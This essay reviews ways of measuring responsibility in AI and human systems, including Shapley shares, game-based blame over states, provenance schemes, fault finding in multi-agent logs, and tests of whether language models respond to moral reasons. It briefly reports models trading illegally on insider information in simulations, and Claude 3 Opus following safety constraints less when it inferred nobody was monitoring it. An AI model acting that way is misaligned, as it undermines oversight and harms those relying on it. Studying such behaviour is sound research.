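The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. Mu and Najib's measure of causal links therefore takes account of an ability, but that ability depends on brakes and tyres, not on recognising reasons. Awkwardly, if the second car slides because its owner fitted bald tyres, those tyres reduce its share. We would want to know who was supposed to maintain them, but the model does not include duties. Mu and Najib say they are not trying to formalise moral responsibility, on which they see no clear consensus, though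 they hope their method can contribute to doing so.

Hiller and colleagues do try to measure moral responsibility, and they base it on how much each decision raised the probability of a bad outcome. They treat this as a ground for responsibility separate from causation, because an action can raise the probability of a harm without causing it, as some failed attempts do. Like Shapley, they list properties that a measure ought to have. Some of their properties are incompatible, because the minimum contribution some require of an agent conflicts with the maximum others allow. This leaves them with two measures, one for each compatible set of properties, and no mathematical grounds for choosing between them.

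Hiller and colleagues also leave out of their model any estimate of what the other agents will probably do. They don't want to permit the excuses that such estimates would give agents, and the estimates are very hard to make objectively. In one of their examples, two programs can each run a costly test for a faulty part, and the second doesn't know whether the first has done so. If both skip the test, the second might be excused because the first was likely to run it. Leaving out the probabilities rules out that excuse. This may well be right, but it is a moral decision, and a reader who saw only the final score wouldn't know it had been made.

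### Giving shares to states

Some researchers assign responsibility to the states of a system rather than to agents. A state is a situation the system can be in, such as "invoice waiting for approval", and transitions connect it to the states that can follow. Christel Baier and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) also covers requirements other than avoiding bad states, such as eventually reaching a good one.

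We start with a run in which the system failed and pick a group of states. At each state on that run outside the group, we remove every transition except the one the system took. We then imagine a game in which one player chooses the next transition at states in the group and an opponent chooses at all other states. If the first player can guarantee that the system meets its requirement, the group had the power to prevent the failure. The Shapley value then divides the responsibility among the states.

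Suppose a false invoice arrives, joins a queue for automatic approval, moves to "released" and gets paid. When the invoice arrived, the system could have sent it to manual review instead, which could have led to payment or refusal. While the invoice was in the queue, the system could have refused it. Once the invoice was released, the system could only pay it.

A change in the queue alone would have stopped the payment. A change on arrival would have stopped it only if combined with the right choice in manual review. The queue therefore gets 2/3 of the responsibility, arrival and manual review get 1/6 each, and "released" gets none, although it came immediately before the payment. Manual review gets a share even though the invoice never went there.

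This is useful to an engineer because it shows where a change would have done the most good. *Responsibility in Actor-Based Systems* (2024) applies similar games to software made of separate components called actors. Working out who wins one game is fairly quick, because the time grows in proportion to the number of states and arrows. But the basic calculation covers every group of states, and thirty states form more than a billion groups.

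This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring responsibility as a structural state, and it makes no appeal to intention, personhood or virtue. It avoids them by holding the queue responsible instead of a person. But a queue can't explain itself or pay a bill, so someone who wants a responsible party still has to find out who designed the queue and whether they should have designed it differently. Somebody also had to decide that paying this invoice counts as failure, since the arrows would be the same if the firm were happy to pay.

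### Working back from the record

In *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) seek to trace responsibility from a system's components back to people. They argue that AI agents can cause harm by combining tools that each passed a safety review. Without provenance, a record of how an outcome came about and who was behind each part of it, they argue that every party can blame another.

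In their scheme, a party's causal contribution is the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability if we remove or neutralise that party's decisions. They also ask whether a reasonably informed actor in the party's role should have foreseen the harm, so that nobody can escape by keeping poor records. Responsibility has to satisfy three conditions:

- Proportionality: a party's share is proportional to its causal contribution if it could have foreseen the harm, and is 0 otherwise.
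- Completeness: the parties' shares, plus a residual share for institutions, add up to 1.
- Non-evasion: a party that made a foreseeable contribution always gets a share above 0.

The remaining responsibility falls on institutions that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through certification, monitoring or compensation, but failed to do so.

In the invoice case at 3–0, with the three suppliers as the parties, neutralising any one checker's approval leaves the other two, so the firm still pays. Each supplier's causal contribution is therefore 0, and so is its share of responsibility. Non-evasion doesn't change this, because it applies only to contributions above 0. The completeness condition then places all the responsibility on institutions.

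The scheme gives the firm the whole share because the but-for test found no one else. Nobody measured what any institution contributed. Giving the firm the whole share might be a good answer if its controls were poor. If no institution had the authority and capacity to act, Hu and colleagues' definition doesn't assign the residual to anyone.

In a 2–1 vote, each approving supplier has a contribution of 1, and the conditions require their shares to be equal if both could have foreseen the harm. The conditions don't fix the size of the shares. Giving the suppliers 50 per cent each satisfies all three conditions, and so does giving them 40 per cent each and leaving 20 per cent for institutions.

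Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs human judgement. They divide responsibility into dimensions such as law, ethics and professional standards, and the total depends on the weight given to each. They want people to set those weights before deployment and debate them publicly. Giving responsibility a number therefore does not remove all value judgements, but this approach makes at least some of them visible.

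The paper supports the proposal with preliminary experiments in which software monitors estimate an AI agent's risk of failure from the log of its actions as it works. On four sets of test tasks, the trained monitors did much better than chance and better than a language model without special training. One warning sign in web-browsing tasks was a misdirected search, which tended to occur about a quarter of the way through and carried an estimated failure risk of 0.51.

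An early warning like this could be valuable, but it doesn't measure causal contribution. A monitor can be trained to predict failure from misdirected searches, which often precede it, without any information about whether the task would have succeeded if the agent had searched properly. Hu and colleagues trace the misdirected search to a tool's developer, who hadn't specified what the tool should retrieve. That attribution rests on their own judgement about whose job it was, not on the monitor's output.

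### Finding the agent at fault

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can identify the agent at fault by reading a log of the failed task. They collected failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on a task, such as answering a question that requires browsing the web. Three human experts marked which agent was responsible for each failure and at which step it made the decisive mistake. The resulting data set, Who&When, contains 184 tasks.

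A mistake is decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success, assuming that the later steps go correctly too. If there are several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts. Suppose our three checkers examine the false invoice one after another, and all three approve it. Correcting the first checker's approval would have stopped the payment, since we assume the other two would then get it right. Correcting the second's would also have stopped it, but correcting only the third's would have been too late. By this definition the first checker is responsible and the other two are not, though all three made the same mistake. That is sensible for someone repairing a system, who has to start somewhere, but it would be an odd way to decide whom to charge for the loss.

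The researchers compared three ways of using a language model to find the mistake: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until the model found a mistake, and repeatedly halving the log. Reading everything at once was best for finding the agent responsible, with an average accuracy of 53.5 per cent. Going step by step was best for finding the mistaken step, but averaged only 14.2 per cent. Random guessing would average about 21 per cent for the agent and 12 per cent for the step, so the models helped somewhat with the agent and very little with the step. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy for the step fell almost to zero.

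Models built for reasoning didn't reliably do better. OpenAI's o1 was better than GPT-4o at finding the step but worse at finding the agent when it read the whole log at once. Using one method to pick the agent and another to search only that agent's steps raised step accuracy on one hand-built system from 7.9 to 12.3 per cent, but required much more computation.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites later work on the problem, including RAFFLES, a 2025 method that uses step-by-step reasoning to attribute faults.

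Better models may not remove a difficulty that the human experts had. The experts spent about 84 hours on the annotations and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of them. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to choose the most serious mistake, a choice that Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. They discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed, so in those cases a model that matched them perfectly would reproduce a negotiated judgement.

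The models did better on totals than on individual failures. In the hand-built system, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that caused the most failures. A firm could use a result like that to decide which checker to replace, but not to decide who should pay for a particular invoice.

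## Testing whether an AI system has the capacity for responsibility

A firm can find the checker that made the decisive mistake without learning whether that checker could have avoided it. A smoke alarm with a flat battery can also fail at the decisive moment, but nobody blames it. On the capacity view, a party is open to blame only if it could recognise a reason to act differently and act on it. To test an AI system for these abilities, an evaluator first has to say what observable behaviour would be evidence of them.

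### Guidance control

The man in Frankfurt's thought experiment acted of his own accord, although the neuroscientist would have stopped him from doing anything else. In *Responsibility and Self Expression*, Fischer says that an agent can be in control of its behaviour even if it could not have behaved differently.

Fischer and Ravizza call this guidance control in *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter first published in 1998. Roughly, an agent has it when the action comes from the agent's own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. The mechanism is whatever process produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a brain implant. It is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which, with the same process operating, the agent would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it.

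This standard is so low that a checker could meet it by refusing invoices with an overcharge of exactly £1,000, even if it did not recognise a £2,000 overcharge as a reason to refuse. Fischer and Ravizza's final version therefore requires the mechanism to be regularly receptive, which means that the reasons it recognises form an understandable pattern and include some moral ones. Their requirement for action is still weak, since the mechanism has to act on a reason to do otherwise in only one possible situation, and that reason need not be moral. They defended this by arguing that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any.

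Alfred Mele tested this defence with the case of Fred, whose agoraphobia has kept him indoors for ten years. He stays at home even when his daughter gets married next door. He would run outside if the house caught fire, so he meets Fischer and Ravizza's standard for reactivity, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding.

### Normative competence and group agents

David Brink and Dana Nelkin require more. A responsible agent must be reasonably able both to tell right from wrong and to act on that judgement in spite of fear or temptation. They call these abilities the cognitive and volitional parts of normative competence. Fred's willingness to flee a fire would not be enough. The agent also needs a fair opportunity to act well, which someone at gunpoint lacks. If the firm's software lets a checker refuse only five invoices a day, even a very competent checker has no fair opportunity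 to refuse the sixth, so the evaluator would have to examine the software's settings as well as the checker.

These abilities need not belong to one human mind. Christian List and Philip Pettit's conditions for holding a group responsible include understanding the options and controlling the choice. They point out that a group can reach a judgement that none of its members shares. For example, a committee of three people might have a policy of paying an invoice only if the goods arrived, the price is as agreed and the supplier is genuine.

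| | Goods arrived? | Price agreed? | Supplier genuine? | Should the firm pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the committee votes on each of the three questions and then applies its policy, it pays, although every member thinks it shouldn't. An evaluator would learn little about how this committee responds to reasons by interviewing its members one by one. It would be better to send the committee some invoices and see which ones it pays.

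The example is weaker evidence that machines can be responsible than it seems, because three people still have to understand the questions, and the committee's procedure only combines their answers. If three software checkers replaced these people, we would again have to ask whether the checkers understand anything.

### A test with matched invoices

The evaluator can write the test cases in pairs that differ in only one detail. For example, both invoices in a pair might bill for sixty chairs, but one comes with a purchase order for sixty and the other with a purchase order for forty. If the checker treats them differently, the purchase order is the likely reason.

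For each invoice, the evaluator records whether the checker identifies the flaw and, separately, whether it approves the invoice. The checker should approve invoices with the same command that releases the money in its ordinary work, since a system can say it would do one thing and then do another. The evaluator then repeats each pair with different wording, which shouldn't affect the decision, and with larger and smaller sums, which might.

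Suppose a checker examines 100 false invoices and a sound version of each. It names the flaw in 90 of the false invoices and rejects 60 of those 90. It also rejects 10 of the sound ones. Its receptivity is 90/100, or 0.90, and its reactivity is 60/90, or 0.67.

The test includes sound invoices because a checker that rejected everything would otherwise seem to react perfectly. Each has to be compared with its twin, not just counted. If the twins of the 10 rejected sound invoices are all among the 60, the purchase order changed the checker's conduct in only 50 pairs, and its reactivity falls to 50/90, or 0.56. If none are, reactivity stays at 0.67.

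Two very different checkers could have a reactivity of 0.67. One always rejects the same 60 invoices and always approves the other 30, perhaps because it never acts on a certain kind of flaw. The other rejects each of the 90 with a probability of two-thirds, so it can act on every flaw but does so unreliably. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to run each checker on each invoice many times.

The checker may have been able to reject a false invoice that it approved. A clerk who takes bribes recognises false invoices and approves them anyway, though he is as able to reject them as his honest colleagues. To test this, the evaluator could add an incentive, such as telling the checker that an auditor will review the day's approvals. The original score of 0.67 measured how often the checker rejected false invoices without that incentive. If it now rejects 24 of the 30 it had approved, and still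 rejects the other 60, it was able to act on its reasons in at least 84 of the 90 cases, or 0.93.

If all ten flaws the checker missed involved altered bank details, it may be unable to recognise that kind of flaw at all. Critics of Fischer and Ravizza have objected that an agent can satisfy their conditions while acting against a reason it could not have recognised, and that it is then wrong to hold the agent responsible. An evaluator can avoid this problem by reporting receptivity separately for each kind of flaw, since an average of 0.90 would hide a score of 0 for bank details.

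Someone also has to choose a pass mark. For Fischer and Ravizza, a system that rejected a single invoice for a good reason would be reactive enough. Brink and Nelkin would require much more, and it's unclear whether a score of 0.67 would satisfy them. Testing more invoices won't resolve this dispute, because it is about when blame is fair.

### What tests of current models have found

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them for the right reasons. They identify three obstacles to testing for competence. A model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it, moral decisions depend on many considerations at once, and people around the world disagree about morality. They recommend some tests designed to expose false competence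 and others designed to confirm real competence.

Most existing tests focus mainly on whether a model's judgements match people's, according to *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar). *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) instead looks for five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing their importance, connecting them with moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and noticing when information is missing. For example, a checker that has no purchase order to look at should notice this and ask for one.

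Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, tested something close to receptivity. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases. Then they added material that shouldn't matter, such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat, and asked again. A program scored how similar the two lists were in meaning. The models' average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, whereas lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but it affected their content much less.

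The researchers concede that a model could get a perfect score by giving the same bland list every time. That worry seems overstated, because the baseline comparison would show that the model's lists for unrelated cases are also similar. A more serious limitation, which they also acknowledge, is that analysing a case in writing is not the same as acting well in it.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, are also optimistic. Earlier researchers had marked models' essays on moral dilemmas using schemes written by philosophers, with disappointing results. Zhu and Lazar asked the models to write marking schemes themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the schemes written by three leading models covered between 83.6 and 89.0 per cent of what the philosophers had included, while the same models' essays scored between 68.2 and 71.9. They conclude that models can identify more moral considerations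 than they include in their essays.

However, four much smaller models did almost as well. Mistral 7B's marking schemes captured 85.7 per cent, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.6. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have plenty of moral knowledge. But the task might be too easy, perhaps because the automated judge gives credit for general points that apply to almost any dilemma.

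Other researchers have changed the case itself to see whether models choose differently. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas in which they could keep or break a moral rule. The researchers then spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering more vividly, or replaced the strangers in the story with the decision-maker's family. Most of these changes made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

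The models may not have been responding to reasons. The first two changes only described the same consequences more forcefully, so the models may just have been susceptible to rhetoric. Putting family members in danger does change the facts, but a strict utilitarian would say it shouldn't affect the decision. The evaluator can't call a change relevant without taking a position on questions like this.

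Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) report the most discouraging results in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They observed how nine models acted in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a factory could stop a chemical leak without waiting for the lawyers' approval. In another, a support agent could recommend an expensive upgrade to a confused elderly customer. In the third, an agent for a financial company could answer a question about customer data or just send a link to the privacy policy. The researchers wrote each job in five wordings and at five levels of stakes, and ran every combination 100 times.

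When the stakes were held constant, changing only the wording shifted how often a model took the action by up to 99 percentage points. For eight of the nine models, the gap exceeded 50 points in at least one job. The models' responses to rising stakes were more orderly. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade in 96 per cent of runs when it cost almost nothing and in 2 per cent when it cost half the customer's monthly pension.

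Libert and colleagues measure this orderliness by dividing the net change in the rate by its total movement. Suppose a checker rejects 20, 40, 60, 50 and 90 per cent of false invoices as the amount at stake rises. The net change is 70 points and the total movement is 90, so the checker scores 0.78 before a correction for chance. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9.

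They also measure decisiveness, using the formula 1 − 4p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the model takes the action. A model that always or never takes it scores 1, and one that takes it half the time scores 0. A checker that rejects each false invoice with probability two-thirds would score only 0.11. In the financial job, six of the nine models scored below 0.20.

Three jobs are too few to rank the models, and newer models may do better. But comparing this study with the more optimistic ones suggests that models are steadier at naming the relevant considerations than at acting on them. Zhu and Lazar mention work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional material shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent. When Kilov and colleagues used emotional stories from the same work, the stories barely changed which features models listed. The comparison is loose because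 the models and cases differed, but the invented checker shows the same pattern, scoring 0.90 for receptivity and 0.67 for reactivity.

If current models recognise reasons reliably but act on them erratically, they do better by Fischer and Ravizza's standard than by Brink and Nelkin's.

### Whether good scores could be imitation

A language model is trained on a huge amount of moral argument, so it could have learned the right phrases without being able to follow the reasons behind them. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that suggest this. One is "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the principles a model states and its judgements about particular cases. Another is "moral mimicry", in which a model adjusts its justifications to suit whoever seems to be asking.

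People reading the answers can be misled too. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. This is a good reason to give more weight to what a checker does than to how well it explains itself.

Evaluators can make imitation harder by using reasons that the training text is unlikely to contain. For example, the evaluator might tell the checker that somebody stole the firm's approval stamp on Tuesday. A checker that had only learned to trust stamped invoices would keep trusting them. A checker that followed the reason would distrust stamps dated after the theft, still accept earlier ones, and trust stamps again once the firm issued a new design.

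If a checker passed hundreds of tests like this, each with a new reason, a functionalist would see little basis for the charge of imitation. Others might still say that the checker understood nothing, but their disagreement with the functionalist would no longer be about anything the checker does.

### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is sceptical that language models can be responsible agents. For Keshet, a responsible agent must be able to make commitments and regard its actions as its own, and its thoughts must mean something to it, not just to the people who interpret them. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer that reads 22°C only because we know how to read it, and when the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty rather than mistaken. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer in this respect.

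A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then usually draws one at random. The same question can therefore get different answers, but Keshet argues that this variation isn't a choice between them. Generating several answers and keeping the most common one isn't a choice either, because that is another statistical selection.

Keshet is surely right that randomness isn't choice. Libert and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which a model can trade illegally on inside information. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model's output more random, from 0 to 0.6 increased DeepSeek V3.1's rate of illegal trading from 5.3 to 53.3 per cent, but it is implausible that the added randomness gave the model ten times as much freedom.

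But in the same experiment, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused to trade illegally at every temperature. Sampling made no difference to their decision, so it can't be why they weren't choosing, if they weren't. Keshet also argues that statistical correlations govern what models do and that reasons therefore don't, but this doesn't follow. We could describe a clerk's decision entirely as signals between brain cells, and it would still be true that she rejected the invoice because of the purchase order.

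In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) similarly replies that critics confuse the task a model was trained on, predicting text, with how it does that task. Predicting text well may require an internal model of the world. Sekatskaya claims that current models "already display some reasons-responsiveness", citing how they balance instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. No fixed rule determines how a model should respond to a friend's mediocre novel, for instance, so it has to work out what honesty and kindness require in that case.

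The claim is more modest than it sounds, because Sekatskaya relies on Fischer and Ravizza's initial, weak test, not their final version. Sekatskaya also doesn't say that current models are full agents, since that would take a lasting memory and a stable personality. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped recommending the upgrade as the price rose, which is better evidence for the claim than the example of the novel because the researchers changed one consideration and measured the effect.

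Keshet would accept the measurements but reject the conclusion. If responsibility requires thoughts that mean something to the system itself, no number of matched invoices can establish it, and the middle claim, that we can measure moral responsibility without appeal to intention, personhood or virtue, is false. One objection to Keshet's requirement is that it makes a machine's conduct irrelevant to whether it is responsible, while we usually treat a person's conduct as good evidence that they understand what they are doing.

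Commitment may be easier to test than Keshet allows. Fleig-Goldstein (2025), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that a system is committed to a norm if it can change its strategy when its internal limits change, so that it keeps making the best use of its resources in pursuing the norm. The harder it is to disrupt this ability, the stronger the commitment. An evaluator might halve the time a checker has for each invoice. A checker committed to catching fraud would stop correcting the formatting and keep comparing quantities with the purchase order. Keshet could reply that the firm gave the checker this goal, so the commitment is the firm's.

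### Whose mechanism it is

Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition requires an agent to have taken responsibility for the mechanism that produces its actions, which people normally do as they grow up. A child learns that her choices have effects, comes to accept that others may fairly praise or blame her for them, and bases this view of herself on evidence.

To test whether a checker has an accurate view of its own effects, an evaluator could ask it to predict which invoices it will approve and what will happen next, then see whether it predicts better than another model with the same records. Testing whether it accepts that blame is fair is much harder. Developers can train almost any model to write "I take full responsibility", so that sentence is weak evidence that the model accepts the blame.

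Outside interference makes the problem worse. Sauter and Schirmer found that they could make a model more or less sensitive to context by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. If somebody secretly did the same to our checker and raised its reactivity from 0.67 to 0.90, it would do better on the test, but we would have more reason to doubt that the mechanism was its own.

Sekatskaya suggests that a system changes freely if the changes come from within and fit its "personality frame", meaning its stable preferences, values and ways of reasoning. We could investigate this by looking at the system's history, and a developer can keep a much fuller record of changes to the software than anyone has of a person's childhood. But the system's first personality frame came from outside, through training. People also get their first values from others, and we usually call that upbringing rather than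 manipulation. We could learn from the record who changed what and when, but we would still have to decide which changes to count as manipulation.

### A careful disposition and virtue

The capacity view might seem to measure virtue under another name. If a checker reliably rejected false invoices for years, however they were worded, we might call it careful. In a clerk, we would call the same quality conscientiousness and consider it a virtue.

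A measure of the capacity for responsibility can leave out virtue as long as it measures what a system is able to do. A clerk who takes bribes is not virtuous, but he is responsible for the false payments because he was able to refuse them. A score for how well a system usually behaves, such as the reactivity score of 0.67, comes closer to measuring character. An evaluator who used it to measure capacity would excuse the corrupt clerk, because his bad conduct would count as a lack of capacity.

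A reliable disposition is not enough for virtue as Aristotle understood it. He held that a virtuous person knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a firm character. Firmness is the easiest of these to measure, but it isn't always a good sign. In the financial job, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was so consistently open with customers that it kept giving details from internal documents when an honest, sensible person would have sent the link. By then the legal team had said the documents contained errors, and the customer had asked for the link instead.

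A model's firmness in one task may not carry over to another. Libert and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an overall score of 0.99 for the chemical leak and 0.21 for the financial job. We expect conscientious people to be more consistent than this across different kinds of work, although they sometimes aren't. Libert and colleagues also warn that training models to score well on their measures could produce rigid rule-following.

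An evaluator can partly test whether a system is careful for its own sake by comparing how it behaves when it believes it is being monitored and when it believes it is not. Someone who is careful only when the boss is looking is prudent rather than conscientious. Sekatskaya cites a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus followed its safety constraints to a very different extent when it inferred that nobody was monitoring it.

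Even if an invoice checker stayed careful however the request was worded and whether or not anyone was watching, calling that carefulness a virtue would add praise to a measurement of stability. Another checker might approve every invoice from the chairman's brother just as consistently, and it would get the same stability score.

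## Comparing the measures with people's conduct and judgements

We can calculate most of the scores described so far without asking anyone whom they hold responsible. To find out whether the scores measure responsibility, researchers have compared them with people's conduct and judgements.

A measure of responsibility can accurately predict how far a clerk will rely on a machine, or whom people will blame, without showing that the blame is deserved. Early thermometers raised a similar problem. They had to agree roughly with people's sense of hot and cold, or nobody would have thought that they measured temperature. Yet a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, even though a thermometer shows that they are at the same temperature. We can trust the thermometer over touch because thermometers also agree with one another and predict when water will freeze.

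### What the machine leaves unexplained

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure of how much a person contributes when working with a machine. It is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know everything the machine did. Unlike the degree of responsibility, which concerns a single past event, this measure averages over many decisions, so a designer can use it before anything has gone wrong.

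Uncertainty here means entropy, written H and measured in bits. For an event whose possible results have probabilities p, H = −Σ p log₂ p, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit and a certainty has 0. If Y is the machine's advice and X is the decision of a person who has the last word, then:

responsibility = H(X|Y) / H(X) = [H(X,Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the decision that remains once we know the advice, and H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the two together. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) repeats the formula but subtracts H(X) instead of H(Y). This must be a slip, because the two sides would not generally be equal.

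Suppose the firm replaces its three checkers with a clerk and a machine that advises her. The machine recommends paying half the invoices and refusing the rest. The clerk overrules 10 per cent of its recommendations of each kind, so she also pays half the invoices, and H(X) is 1 bit. Given the advice, the remaining uncertainty is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so her responsibility is 0.47.

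The score depends on how well we can predict someone's decisions from the advice, not on how often she disagrees with it. This is why someone who overrules one recommendation in ten has nearly half the responsibility, odd as that may seem. A clerk who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would score 1, while one who always did the opposite of what the machine advised would score 0, because we could predict his every decision from the advice.

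The clerk's reasons for overruling the machine make no difference to the score. Suppose the machine is wrong about a tenth of the invoices it would pay and a tenth of those it would refuse. A careful clerk corrects every mistake. A lazy clerk rolls a ten-sided die for each invoice and overrules the machine whenever he rolls a one. He gets 82 per cent of the decisions right, whereas the machine alone would get 90 per cent right. Both clerks score 0.47. Under the model's assumption that there is no random noise inside the system, everything the machine doesn't explain counts as the person's contribution.

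Douer and Meyer could accept this result, since they claim to measure only causal responsibility, and the die did change some outcomes. But they also offer the score as a measure of meaningful human control, reasoning that such control requires some causal responsibility. That makes causal responsibility necessary for control but not sufficient. The lazy clerk has plenty of it and no meaningful control. An auditor would have to check whether he overrules the machine more often when it is wrong to notice the problem.

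A low score can mislead too. Suppose the careful clerk never looks at the machine's advice, but reads every invoice and decides correctly. Her decisions are the same as before, so her score is still 0.47, although switching off the machine would now change nothing. If the machine became perfect, her score would fall to 0. The formula can't distinguish following the advice from agreeing with it independently. It measures how much a person adds to what the machine would have decided anyway, which would help the firm decide whether it needs a clerk. To find out who controls the payments, we need to change the advice and see whether the decisions change, as we do in a causal model.

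Even with these faults, the model supports a useful warning that requiring a human to approve each decision doesn't guarantee that the human will affect many of them. Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon system whose operator can always overrule the machine. If the machine and the operator have the same preferences, and the machine is more than twice as good at distinguishing targets from other objects, the operator's responsibility falls below 20 per cent.

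### Two experiments with rectangles

That calculation assumes an operator who uses the machine's advice perfectly. Douer and Meyer tested what real people do by asking 60 students at Tel Aviv University to play quality inspectors. Each rectangle on the screen stood for a factory item, and defective items tended to be longer than sound ones. The lengths overlapped, so a student could never be sure. A red or green light showed the machine's classification. Students gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a sound item and two for accepting a defective one.

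Half the students had a hard version of the task, with a lot of overlap, and half had an easier one. They all did 100 trials with a machine that classified 87 per cent of items correctly and 100 with one that classified 69 per cent correctly.

In a second experiment, 30 other students did the hard version with two machines. One was the accurate machine from the first experiment. The other was just as good at distinguishing the items but so cautious that it gave a red light for 65 per cent of the sound ones.

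Measured responsibility comes from applying the formula to the students' actual decisions. Felt responsibility comes from their answers, on a scale from 1 to 7, to three questions about how much they had relied on the machine. A higher figure for felt responsibility in the table means the students felt they had contributed more themselves.

| Task | Machine | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
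|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easier | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easier | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard (second experiment) | Accurate but cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

In the first experiment, leaving aside the variation due to other factors, the machine's accuracy accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in measured responsibility and 48 per cent in felt responsibility. The difficulty of the task accounted for 15 and 23 per cent respectively. Results with the cautious machine confirmed a less obvious prediction, that people would rely less on a very capable machine if its priorities differed from theirs.

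Across the six rows, the correlation is 0.98 between predicted and measured responsibility and 0.94 between measured and felt responsibility. A high correlation is compatible with large errors, because predictions that are all wrong by the same amount can still correlate perfectly with the measurements. In both experiments, students who had the hard task and the accurate machine took on more than three times as much responsibility as the model predicted.

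They did this by trusting their own eyes too much. On Douer and Meyer's scale for the ability to distinguish the items, these students scored 2.0 with the machine's help, while the machine alone scored 2.3, so they would have done better to copy the light. Their extra responsibility made their work worse, as it did for the clerk with the die.

The agreement between measured and felt responsibility is also weaker evidence than it seems, because none of the three questions mentioned responsibility. The answers show that people have a fair idea of how much they relied on a machine. A separate question asked whether a human aided by the system remains responsible for the classification. Students who had the hard task and the accurate machine gave an average answer of 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale, although the model puts such a person's responsibility at only 12 per cent. Perhaps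 they were thinking of the inspector's duty, which doesn't lessen when the machine improves.

### Judging members of a team

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) compares the degree of responsibility with people's judgements about groups. It begins with a siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a barrister who was aiming a gun at the police. Any one of the three wounds would have killed him, so under the but-for test no marksman caused his death, while Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a score of 1/3. An inquest found that the shots were lawful, so the marksmen were causally but not legally responsible for the death. The jury also criticised the police for not letting the barrister's wife speak to him, but decided that this had not contributed to his death. His family and friends disagreed. Nobody could observe what would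 have happened if she had spoken to him, so even careful human judgements don't always provide a single standard for testing a measure.

Suppose a team wins if Ann succeeds and at least one of Bob and Cat succeeds too. Ann is Bob's complement, because his success helps only if she succeeds too, and Cat is his substitute. If Bob and Cat fail but Ann succeeds, Bob could have won the game by succeeding, so his degree of responsibility for the loss is 1. If Bob and Ann fail but Cat succeeds, Bob's failure made no difference, so his degree of responsibility is 0. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) reports three experiments in which people's judgements followed the same pattern. People gave more blame to a player who failed when that player's complement succeeded than when the substitute did.

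The formula does less well if all three fail. Each of them then scores 1/2, because each would have been decisive if one other person had succeeded. But the team could not have won without Ann, whereas it could have won without Bob. Lagnado and colleagues distinguish criticality, which is an agent's importance before anyone acts, from pivotality, which is whether the agent makes a difference to the outcome. They argue that people's judgements of responsibility depend on both, and support this with an experiment that varied both. On their account, people should hold Ann more responsible than Bob.

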